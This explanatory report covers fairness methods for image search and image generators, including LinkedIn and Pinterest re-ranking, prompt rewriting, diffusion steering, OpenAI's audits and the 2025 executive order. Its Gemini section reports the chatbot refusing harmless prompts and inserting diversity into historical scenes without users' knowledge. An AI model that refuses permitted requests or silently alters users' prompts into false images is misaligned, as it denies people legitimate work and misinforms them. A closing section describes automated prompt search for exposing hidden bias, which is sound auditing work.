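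For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave half of several hundred thousand recruiters the new ranking and the other half the old one. The share of searches that met the minimum for every gender at every position rose from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 candidates, the most underrepresented gender had about 77% of its target share under the old ranking and 99% under the new one. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by less than 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then gave all recruiters the new ranking.

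Geyik and colleagues preferred re-ranking to retraining because it works with any model and can run as the last step, after other business rules have removed candidates. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), the original list was skewed partly because men tend to list skills at a lower level of proficiency than women do and often engage more aggressively with recruiters.

LinkedIn has since added other measures. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reports that in August 2022 the company announced "Diversity Nudges", which notify recruiters when the gender mix of their talent pool is unbalanced. A recruiter can then widen the search, which changes who is in the pool and not just their order.

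A year later, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) set out a framework with two separate duties. The AI model should treat people equally, so candidates with the same score should be equally likely to suit the job, whatever their gender. Correcting for unequal outcomes is part of product design, and the framework includes re-ranking in that work. Suppose a search returns 80 men and 20 women on five pages, and this matches the qualified population. Re-ranking could put four women on each page. Raising women's total above 20 would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender, and the framework does not leave that decision to the engineers who build the model.

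### Pinterest's range of skin tones

Pinterest, a site where people collect and search for pictures, re-ranks fashion and beauty images by visible skin tone. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) describe how the system developed in *Representation Online Matters*. They measured diversity as the share of queries whose top results, usually the top ten, included every range of skin tones. They ignored pictures that show no skin.

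Their first version took turns. It sorted the pictures above a minimum score by skin tone range and repeatedly took the best one from each. The order ignored how much relevance each turn cost, so they replaced it with a determinantal point process, which chooses a set of pictures Y to maximise

2θ Σ u_i + ln det(S_Y)

The first term adds up the usefulness scores u_i, weighted by θ. S_Y is a matrix of how similar the chosen pictures are in skin tone, and its determinant shrinks as they become more alike. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.99 when s = 0.1 and 0.19 when s = 0.9. Like Steck's formula, this one trades relevance against variety, but it has no target share.

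The table shows the results of tests on ordinary users in two parts of the site. Each percentage compares the new version with the one it was tested against.

| Where and when | Change | Diversity | Use of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, October 2020 | Taking turns | +250% | Rose |
| Search, April 2021 | Determinant instead of turns | Little change | Rose |
| Search, August 2022 | More varied candidates | +14% | Rose |
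| Related products, autumn 2020 | Taking turns | +270% | No clear change |
| Related products, spring 2022 | Determinant instead of turns | Slightly lower | Clicks and saves up over 5% |

These results are good evidence that a large site can show more skin tones without driving users away. How diverse the pages became is less clear, because Silva and colleagues don't give the starting share of fully diverse queries. An increase of 250% makes that share 3.5 times as large, so it could have risen from 4% to 14% or from 20% to 70%. Even a page with seven light-skinned people and one person from each of three darker ranges would count as fully diverse.

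Users' continued interest suggests that the old ranking could have been both more relevant and more varied. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a mixed page satisfied more searchers than a page of one kind. But the tests covered fashion and beauty, where people have practical reasons to look for a particular skin tone, so the gain might be smaller for searches like "bus driver".

### When the right pictures are missing

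Re-ranking can only choose from the pictures the search has found. If a search finds 100 good pictures of male plumbers and three of female plumbers, a page showing five men and five women must include two women who aren't plumbers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to matter little on the web, where there are many more pictures to choose from. It could still matter for rare jobs and small collections, such as a newspaper's archive.

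A designer can set a minimum score and accept an unequal page when a group has no more results that meet it. In that case, LinkedIn's algorithm can move to the next group, and Pinterest's can skip the empty list or merge neighbouring skin tone ranges. Silva and colleagues warn that a minimum score is safe only if the model scores all groups fairly, because otherwise the minimum removes one group's pictures before re-ranking begins.

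Large engines have a related problem, because they first fetch a few hundred or thousand candidates from a much larger pool and rank only those. Pinterest therefore changed the fetching too. On the page that greets new users, it fetched up to twice as many candidates as it needed and chose a varied subset, which raised the diversity measure by 63%. In related products, it reserved places for each skin tone range during the fetch, which raised diversity by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the final results. Fetching more varied candidates therefore did not help much until the ranking made use of them.

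Researchers who work on text search disagree about where to intervene. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for correcting only the re-ranker, since changing the fetch can lose relevant documents that no later step can recover. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) found that even nearly perfect relevance ranking did not make results much fairer, and recommends more varied sources and a wider fetch. Both can be right, because an engineer needs to change the fetch only when the candidates include too few suitable pictures.

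### When the labels are wrong or unwelcome

Re-ranking balances the labels, so mistakes in the labels carry over to the page. In the earlier example, the classifier is right for 90% of both women and men, and the pool has 20% women. Only 18 of every 26 pictures it labels as women show women, and so do 2 of every 74 it labels as men. A page with 50 pictures labeled as women and 50 labeled as men will therefore contain about 36 women on average. An auditor who uses the same classifier will count exactly 50, so an audit needs labels from another source.

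The best labelling method for one attribute may also be poor for another. On a second set of occupation pictures, zero-shot labels reduced the gender skew from 0.3566 to 0.0443, but the skin tone skew only from 0.5002 to 0.2571. A trained classifier reduced the skin tone skew to 0.0955. Kong and colleagues also adapted an existing selection method that allows for uncertain labels, but on the 45 occupations it left a skew of 0.2498. They think the classifier's uncertainty estimates were unreliable on these pictures.

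Even accurate labels can be intrusive. Guessing the race or religion of a named person who never agreed to it is more intrusive than guessing the skin tone in an advertisement. Pinterest labels pictures, not users, and does not use the skin tone labels to train its ranking models. LinkedIn's framework allows demographic data in a model only as a last resort, and the company invites members to state their own identity. Kong and colleagues say religion is very hard to predict or to have people label, so re-ranking can do little to balance results by religion.

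### Balanced totals that hide a gap

A page can have the right totals and still leave people out. If it shows five light-skinned women and five dark-skinned men, both gender and skin tone are evenly split, but there are no dark-skinned women. Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, measure such gaps with

MPR = max over c of | average of c on the page − average of c in the reference |

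Each c is a test that assigns a number to a picture, for example 1 if it shows a Black woman and −1 if it doesn't. The measure is the largest gap across all the tests.

Oesterling and colleagues searched a collection of faces for ten occupations and examined the top 50 results for each. Kong and colleagues' method raised women's share from 32.2% to 41.4%. It hardly changed the racial mix, which it wasn't designed to do, and Asian women made up 5.6% of the results. Oesterling and colleagues' algorithm, MOPR, adds a constraint for the group with the largest gap in representation, chooses the images again, and repeats. Its results were exactly 50% women and 20% from each of five racial groups. Asian women still made up only 7% and Asian men 13%, because this version used simple tests that add up attributes. With tests that can combine attributes, every combination of gender and race made up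 between about 9% and 11% of the results.

Average similarity to the query fell by about 10%, compared with 6% for Kong and colleagues' method. No algorithm can include every combination of gender, race and age on a short page. Two genders, five racial groups and three age groups make 30 combinations, so a page of ten must leave out at least 20. A designer could aim for balance over many searches instead. LinkedIn's algorithm has a similar limit, as it can guarantee its minimum shares for at most three groups.

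The order of the pictures can also hide a gap. The pairing method returns a set, and if the engine then sorts that set by score, the five pictures in the example appear in the order A, B, D, F, G, with both women at the end. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) points out that people scan the grid of image results sideways as well as down, but still generally favour the highest places.

Geyik and colleagues measure order by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target for the top one, the top two and so on, then averaging the values with more weight on the early ones. When the target is half women, five men followed by five women score 0.48, while a page that alternates between men and women, starting with a man, scores 0.16. LinkedIn's quota prevents the first arrangement because it applies to the top two as well as the top ten.

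### Queries that should not be balanced

Some queries don't mention gender but refer to people whose gender is known. For example, all 56 signers of the American Declaration of Independence were men. A re-ranker that had to add 50 women to the results would have to use actresses in costume or unrelated pictures, and the page would misinform anyone who trusted it.

The wording of a query doesn't always show whether its results should be balanced. *BioPro* (2025), a method for image generators and captioning systems, follows the usual rule for generated pictures, which is to balance neutral prompts and leave alone those that name a gender. "Signers of the Declaration of Independence" contains no gendered word, so a system that looked only at wording would treat it as neutral and balance it, even though all the signers were men. The designer needs a third category for queries about particular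 people or events, where accuracy comes first. Dates can matter too, since "engineers in 1900" refers to a different workforce from "engineer".

Pinterest avoids most of these cases by re-ranking only in selected categories. It chose them using research with its users and data on how often people add skin tone words to similar searches. An image search engine could likewise re-rank only searches for a list of occupations. The list would miss other neutral queries that should return varied results, such as "a person cooking", but the results for those queries would stay as they were. Silva and colleagues plan to replace their selected categories with a model that learns from the query, the language and the context which requests to diversify.

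## Changing what image generators show

An image generator creates each picture rather than choosing from stored ones, so an operator who wants a different mix of people has to change the prompt, the steps that turn noise into a picture, or the model itself. Anyone who can type a prompt can change it. Changing the steps requires access to the model's internal calculations, and changing the model requires both that access and a training run.

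### Rewriting the prompt

Some versions of Stable Diffusion draw a woman every time they are given the prompt "a photo of a nurse". A system that rewrites prompts first checks whether the text specifies a gender. This prompt doesn't, so the system picks "male" or "female" at random according to a target distribution, such as half women and half men, and adds the word to the prompt. The generator then receives "a photo of a male nurse" or "a photo of a female nurse". The user typically sees only the picture, not the rewritten prompt.

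Choosing at random whether each prompt asks for a man or a woman can still give a lopsided set. A system that makes ten pictures at once can avoid this by writing five prompts for men and five for women.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) uses such quotas to match a distribution the user chooses. If group g has a target share of q_g and the user wants N pictures, the system makes about q_g × N of them with that group's prompt. When the user asks for real-world proportions, GPT-4o supplies the figures with sources and a confidence score. For a prompt such as "a happy person", for which there are no population statistics, the system gives equal shares to the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale.

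The researchers tested 30 occupations, with 50 ordinary pictures and 50 pictures for each target. In high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO, people with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% of the pictures to 30% under the equal-shares target. In low-status jobs, the darkest type alone fell from 34% to 18%. The prompt "A person suspected of a crime" had produced mostly people with darker skin, and the rewritten prompts brought each skin type to within two percentage points of an equal share. The researchers rejected arrest records as a target for that prompt because the records partly reflect how the police work.

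These results concern skin tone. For gender, the study provides only example pictures, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for nurses. Quotas taken from labour statistics use racial labels, while the evaluation measures skin tone, and the two don't correspond exactly.

Adding a word to a prompt does not guarantee a picture that matches it. EntiGen, an older method that adds fixed wording to prompts, gave 78% of the people in high-status jobs dark skin when the target was a third. The researchers think captions seldom mention light skin because people treat it as the default, so a generator learns little from the phrase "light skin" and a lot from "dark skin". An operator should therefore count how often each group appears in the pictures as well as in the prompts.

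Telling an image generator to be fair works less well than choosing people's traits at random. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT was asked for one picture of each of 11 jobs and produced seven men. With an added instruction to avoid stereotypes, it produced at least ten women (the article contradicts itself about the line cook), and nine of the 11 people had the same short dark hair. If each picture had an even chance of showing a woman, ten or more women would appear only 0.6% of the time. Each request went into a new chat, so ChatGPT couldn't take the earlier pictures into account. If it picks the least stereotypical person every time, it will probably produce the same person every time. But 22 pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

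### Gemini in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. Three weeks later, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate scenes with people of various ethnicities, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the chatbot often downplayed or ignored White people.

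Raghavan (2024), who was the senior vice president in charge of Google's search products, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the day after the pause. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

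Raghavan also described prompts that should not produce a range of people, because they state the person's race, as in "a Black teacher in a classroom", or because they name a cultural or historical setting that, in some cases, implies it. He wrote that Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google had not meant it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

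Google's account doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its standing instructions or the user's prompt, so it doesn't confirm the common assumption that Gemini rewrote prompts. Any of the three changes could produce the mistake it describes, since each can apply a rule about diversity to a prompt where it doesn't belong.

Google immediately turned off images of people, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before their return. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Neither man described a technical fix. Google has since restored images of people. In Balestri's audit of January 2026, a newer Gemini model produced mostly women for phrases that mean "a person",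 so whatever changes Google made did not produce an even mix of women and men by default.

### Deciding whether the prompt is open

OpenAI had made a similar change to its DALL-E 2 generator in 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for prompts about a person that specify neither race nor gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is about half women, although few firefighters are women. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI does not give the starting figure, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

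OpenAI's condition depends on what the prompt specifies, so it protects "a male firefighter" from being changed, as Google meant to do for "a Black teacher". But a check that looks only at the words fails on "signers of the Declaration of Independence", because the prompt doesn't state the signers' gender or race. A re-ranker with the same check would fail too. Before rewriting a prompt, the system must determine whether the attribute is open, which for historical prompts takes knowledge of the event.

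Language models have this kind of knowledge, and OpenAI used one for its next generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the product's risks and safeguards, describes how ChatGPT expanded vague requests and added attributes to descriptions of people. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

OpenAI compared several set-ups by how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with untuned instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. Adding a second language model, which rewrote the prompt again, raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the two-model version was slower and more complex.

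By 2025 OpenAI was testing for the mistake Google had made. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o's built-in image generator using prompts with a predictable answer, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the test looked inspired by Gemini's missteps. OpenAI expects the generator to draw a historically inaccurate picture if a user explicitly asks for one.

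Even a low error rate produces many wrong pictures on a large service. Suppose a generator receives a million prompts about people, and in 20,000 of them the historical context determines the person's race or gender. If a rule mistakes 3% of those for prompts that leave race or gender open, it will wrongly rewrite 600 prompts. One screenshot is enough to expose such a mistake. But if the rule fails to rewrite "a photo of a nurse", the user gets an ordinary picture of a woman, and the skew is visible only across many pictures. A company that worries mainly about bad publicity therefore has a reason to rewrite too few prompts.

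### Steering the picture as it forms

An operator who can run the model on its own computers can steer each picture towards a group while it is being generated, without changing the prompt. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) describes a method that needs no gender labels and no change to the generator.

The operator supplies two sentences, "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". SigLIP 2, the image-text model, turns them into embeddings, and the difference between the two, scaled to length 1, gives a direction Δ. Each picture then gets a score

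S = m · Δ

where m is the embedding that the finished picture will probably have. A higher score means a closer match with "woman". Halfway through generation the picture is still too noisy for SigLIP 2 to read, so a small extra network, the adapter, learns to predict m from the generator's internal activity. It needs one training run per generator and then works for any attribute that the operator can describe.

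At each step, the system ranks the pictures in a batch by S. For a target of half women, it pushes the upper half towards "woman" and the lower half towards "man":

D′ = D ± w σ² ∇S

D is the generator's current estimate of the finished picture, σ is the noise level and w sets the strength of the push. The gradient ∇S is the change to the picture that raises the score fastest. The system adds it to push a picture toward "woman" and subtracts it to push a picture toward "man". If four pictures of nurses score 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, all four look like women, but the system pushes the last two toward "man" because they are already the closest to it.

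The researchers made 500 pictures for each of four jobs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table compares the results with figures they cite from another team, which measured version 1.4 using four wordings of each prompt.

| Job | Women without steering (version 1.4) | Women with steering (version 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4–58% | 51% |
| Firefighter | 1–16% | 57% |
| Nurse | 100% | 71% |
| Receptionist | 99.8–100% | 77% |

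Steering worked well for doctors, slightly overshot for firefighters, and left the other two jobs at about three quarters women. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that guidance can only favour pictures the model might already generate, and male nurses almost never appear in its output. The adapter was trained on the same output, which contained few of them. The method worked much better on a celebrity-face generator that produces many women and men, where the gap from an even split fell from about 18 percentage points to less than one.

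Stable Diffusion may still be able to draw a male nurse when the prompt asks for one. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the related generator SDXL almost always drew the gender named in the prompt. Adding "male" to half the prompts might therefore work better for nurses than steering does, but d'Audiffret and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

The system also has to balance pictures in batches. The tests used batches of 50 or 100, while a user may want only one picture. An operator could draw a target at random for each picture, but could not then choose the pictures that are easiest to steer. Steering one attribute can also shift another. In one experiment, changing how many people wore glasses changed the gender balance.

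### Pictures with several people

Suppose a generator makes eight pictures of four nurses each. The nurses within a picture all share the same race and gender, but the group is different in each picture, so the set is balanced overall. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) found that methods that make a single adjustment to the whole scene tend to produce this result.

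Their own method treats each person in the picture separately. They ran the generator FLUX.1-Dev for 21 steps, and the method starts at step 4, when the outlines of people have begun to form. A small network uses the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the picture relate to each other, to mark each person's area. The system randomly assigns each person a gender and race. Until step 10, it computes an extra version of the picture for each person with an adjusted prompt embedding, and applies the difference only inside that person's area.

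The researchers made 4,500 pictures per method on each of two generators, covering 30 occupations, with two to four people in each picture. They scored variety within a picture from 0, when everyone belongs to the same group, to 1, when the people are as varied as possible. They also measured imbalance across all the pictures, from 0 when groups have equal shares to 1 when only one group appears. Embedding Arithmetic, one of the baselines, applies a single adjustment to the whole scene.

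| Generator and method | Variety within a picture | Race imbalance | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev, unchanged | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| FLUX.1-Dev, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| FLUX.1-Dev, separate steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |
| SD3.5-Large, unchanged | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 |
| SD3.5-Large, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 |
| SD3.5-Large, separate steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 |

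Embedding Arithmetic came closest to equal racial shares overall, but it produced less variety within each picture than the unchanged generators did. Separate steering greatly increased that variety, while three other baselines barely changed it.

On FLUX.1-Dev, gender balance improved less than the variety score suggests. The more common gender's share of the people fell from 80% (an imbalance of 0.608) to 75% (0.504). The method assigned women and men with equal probability, so the generator must have drawn many people with the gender it would have given them anyway. On SD3.5-Large, the more common gender's share fell from 68% to 62%.

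In an online study with 65 completed sessions, participants judged the separately steered pictures more diverse than the unchanged ones 88.5% of the time. They had no clear preference between the two overall, so the extra variety didn't seem to make the pictures worse. Steering does slow generation. On FLUX.1-Dev, a picture took 7.8 seconds without steering, 12.3 seconds with two people and 16.8 seconds with four. The network also finds people less reliably in scenes with four or more people.

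The method doesn't check whether a prompt leaves gender open. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön warn that it would redistribute gender even for "four male doctors", and suggest adding a program that reads the prompt first. Without that program, the method would presumably also redistribute gender in a group of historical figures, and so could repeat Google's mistake.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

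Fine-tuning builds the new distribution into the model, so the operator doesn't have to intervene in each picture. Reward tuning, which can cause skew, judges one picture at a time. A single picture of a nurse can't be half women and half men, so tuning towards a distribution has to judge a batch. A simple loss is

L = Σ (p_g − q_g)²

where p_g is group g's share of the batch and q_g is its target. If 95 of 100 nurses are women and the target is half, the loss is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. With 60 women it falls to 0.02. A classifier estimates the shares, and training adjusts the model to lower the loss, usually with a second term that discourages other changes to the pictures.

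d'Audiffret and colleagues compare their method with published results for a fine-tuning method from 2024 and for DiffLens, which uses labelled pictures to find the features inside the model that carry an attribute and then edits them. All the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same four jobs. Race imbalance is the distance from equal shares of four groups, and would be 0.87 if everyone belonged to one group. FID measures how far the pictures are from a reference set, and a lower value usually means better pictures.

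| Method | Average gap from 50% women | Race imbalance | FID after changing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.9 points | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Debias Anything | 14.1 points | 0.195 | 113.8 |
| DiffLens | 3.3 points | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.5 points | 0.198 | 161.5 |

Fine-tuning and DiffLens came much closer to an even gender split than steering did, probably because they change what the model computes and can therefore make rare pictures common. But the fine-tuned model's pictures had the worst FID, and its age imbalance hardly changed. DiffLens did well on gender and age but left much of the racial skew. Each method ran on only four jobs, and the figure for Debias Anything comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

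A fine-tuned model also applies its new default to prompts its developer didn't have in mind. Training on "a photo of a nurse" could change how the model depicts Florence Nightingale's staff, unless the developer includes historical prompts in the training and penalises changes to them. To change the target later, an operator has to tune the model again, whereas with rewriting or steering they only have to change a number.

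### What OpenAI has published about its generators

Outsiders usually have to audit commercial generators themselves, but OpenAI published its own measurements in the 2025 addendum. It generated 20 pictures per prompt, using prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced both women and men | 35% | 46% |
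| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The newer generator's pictures varied more in race and skin tone, but only slightly more in gender. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If the generator showed the rarer gender 14% of the time, about 5% of sets of 20 pictures would not include it, so the true rate was probably below 14% for most of these prompts.

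The total of 79% men understates the skew within individual prompts. OpenAI also calculated the Shannon entropy for gender, which is 0 when all the pictures for a prompt show one gender and 1 when they are evenly split. If every prompt had produced a 79% to 21% split, the average would have been 0.74. It was 0.27, about the same as if every prompt had produced a 95% to 5% split. Some prompts must therefore have produced almost only men and others almost only women, which partly cancelled out in the total.

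Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", gave 56% men, and each prompt produced both genders at least once in 20 pictures. Someone who tested only group prompts would have thought the generator was nearly balanced.

The choice of prompts may also explain why tests of DALL-E 3 gave such different results. In 2023, OpenAI found that the generator drew mostly young White women by default, and confirmed this in tests with early users. In the 2025 measurements, it drew 86% men. The early users chose their own prompts, while OpenAI wrote the later ones. OpenAI had also changed the instructions for rewriting prompts in between, so the two results don't show how the model itself behaved on the same task.

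OpenAI wrote that its figures don't imply a single correct balance. It said it wanted details left out of a prompt to reflect a relevant range of possibilities and, eventually, the user's location. It counted more frequent variety and higher entropy as progress on gender.

OpenAI's next system cards have no figures on gender, race or skin tone, so readers can't use them to follow that progress. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how often the safeguards stop sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures. The newer generators aren't necessarily more skewed, but a buyer who wants to know has to run an audit.

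### The political dispute

Google's mistake became part of a wider argument in the United States about whether companies should build diversity goals into AI. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles (Federal Register, 2025).

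The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets out two principles for AI models. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from taking a political side or slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

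The order applies to government purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage that says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary from a database of AI laws and policies, says developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output. The order leaves the details to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems.

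Both principles refer to language models, so it is unclear how far they apply to image generation. A diffusion model that turns a prompt directly into a picture is not a language model. But GPT-4o makes pictures within a language model, and many other generators use a language model to expand the prompt, the step where a company might add a person's race or gender.

Trump said at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order also argues, less heatedly, that a social agenda built into a model can distort its output. With Gemini, for example, people who asked for a historical scene got a false one because of a rule they hadn't chosen and couldn't see. A school or museum that used the picture would have misinformed its students or visitors.

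Critics object that the ban is vague. The think tank Brookings asks what being free of DEI means in practice, and says it surely can't require algorithms to favour discrimination. It contrasts the order with the Biden administration's policy, which stressed accountability for unlawful discrimination, particularly when the government uses AI. A company that can't tell what is banned might stop measuring representation altogether, to be safe.

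Google, OpenAI and the White House all want accurate pictures of history, so they have little reason to disagree about the founding fathers. They disagree about prompts such as "a photo of a nurse", where a picture of either a woman or a man is accurate. Removing every diversity rule wouldn't make the generator neutral, because its captions, guidance and reward tuning would still skew its pictures towards one gender. Someone also has to choose the shares of women and men for any rule that is added, and people who dislike the choice can reasonably call it political.

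The two principles don't set the shares a neutral generator should produce. A supplier could match published workforce figures, which fits the emphasis on accuracy, or let each agency set its own target. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* stores the original prompt, the target, its sources and the confidence score for every request, so an agency could check what it had added and why. It is less clear whether officials would accept equal shares as a default or treat them as an ideological judgment.

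## Testing whether a repair holds for other queries

A repair can work for the queries its developers tested and fail for a slightly different one. Google's results for "CEO" may be an example. Women made up 11% of the people in those images in 2013. By early 2022 that figure was close to the percentage of CEOs who were women, according to the University of Washington, but adding "United States" to the query produced a page of mostly men.

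### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) searched Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex for images of ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query. The occupations were truck driver, nurse, cook, police officer, engineer, software developer, computer programmer, biologist, primary school teacher and chief executive officer. Feng and Shah collected up to 200 images per search, more than 18,000 in all. If Amazon's face analysis software found faces in at least half of a search's images, they used its gender labels. Otherwise, crowd workers labelled the images.

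The university's Google screenshots show at least four pictures with women for "CEO" and one for "CEO United States". The pictures that Feng and Shah show from Google and Bing for "CEO UK" are all of men. On the four engines in the main study, adding "United States" changed the share of women, especially among the top 50 images. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different shares, although the gap was smaller further down the results.

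The researchers measured each search's distance from the American workforce with

d = (1/N) Σ D_KL(T ‖ P_k)

T is the gender split in the workforce, P_k is the split among the top k pictures, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum covers the top one picture, the top two, and so on up to the top N. A score of 0 means the results match the workforce at every depth. If women are 28% of the workforce, a page with 8% women throughout scores about 0.17, and so does a page with 57%, because the measure doesn't distinguish underrepresentation from overrepresentation.

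Feng and Shah then tested three ways to re-rank the results. The first gives each picture a fixed chance of swapping places with a random lower one. The second makes such swaps rarer for pictures near the top, on the assumption that these are more relevant. The third moves up the next picture of whichever gender is furthest below its workforce share in the ranking so far. The table compares them with FA*IR, an established fair-ranking method, for six of the ten occupations, searched on Google with "United States" added to the query. The columns for the two swapping methods use the strongest setting tested.

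| Occupation | Google's order | Random swaps | Fewer swaps at the top | Workforce target | FA*IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 | 0.084 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Police officer | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.088 |

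Random swaps brought four of the ten occupations closer to the workforce's gender mix and moved six further away. The workforce target improved all ten. It applies the same rule to every job, but it needs gender labels and a workforce figure, so an engine would still have to recognise "CEO United States" as a search for an occupation. The scores also measure only the gender mix, not how much relevance the new order loses.

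### What the CEO result leaves open

Shah, the senior researcher, said the team had wondered whether Google had fixed the problem only on the surface, and compared such repairs to a game of "whack-a-mole". The study shows that a balanced results page for one query is poor evidence that the page for a closely related query is balanced too. It doesn't show how Google changed its results.

Google may have adjusted the results for "CEO" by hand. It may instead have made a general change to the ranking that worked best for a popular query with plenty of click data, or publishers may have responded to the publicity by posting more photographs of women captioned "CEO". Adding a country name may also change which pictures fit the query. "CEO United States" could favour portraits of the people who run large American companies, few of whom are women, over stock photographs of models in suits.

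Baidu, Naver and Yandex also gave different results when the researchers added "United States" to "CEO", although Feng and Shah describe earlier fixes for "CEO" only at Google and Bing. An extra word can therefore change an engine's results even without a narrow repair. The study also has no earlier figure for "CEO United States", so results for that query may have improved too, from an even lower starting point.

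### Letting software look for failures

Feng and Shah chose the extra words themselves. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, automated this step for image generators. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the method considers 100 possible continuations and tries each on ten half-finished pictures. A small classifier reads the generator's internal activity and estimates the chance that each picture will show a man. The method keeps the ten best continuations and repeats the process. Its score for a prompt s is

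J(s) = ln P(s) + λ ln p_man(s)

P(s) is the probability that the language model would write the prompt, p_man(s) is the average estimated chance of a man, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 10, raising the chance of a man from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 10 × ln 1.5 = 4.1 to the score, enough to offset the prompt being 58 times less likely. With λ = 100, natural wording counts for much less. The same method can look for prompts that favour women.

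Some of the phrases it found look harmless. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised men's share of the pictures from 65% to 95%. Adding "focusing intently" to "artist" raised it from 58% to 79%.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two repaired versions of it, one fine-tuned for fairness and one edited with DiffLens. They produced up to 100 prompts with each method, removed any that revealed the person's gender, and generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt. The table shows men's share of the pictures.

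| Source of the prompts | Unrepaired | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned version looked balanced on its developers' test prompts, but the search found neutral-sounding prompts that produced 76% men. The search deliberately looked for failures, so this figure isn't an estimate of what ordinary users see. The 59% for ordinary prompts from the language model is probably closer, although it partly depends on which jobs the model wrote about. GPT-5 also rated the prompts from the search as less plausible than those written by people (2.60 versus 3.80).

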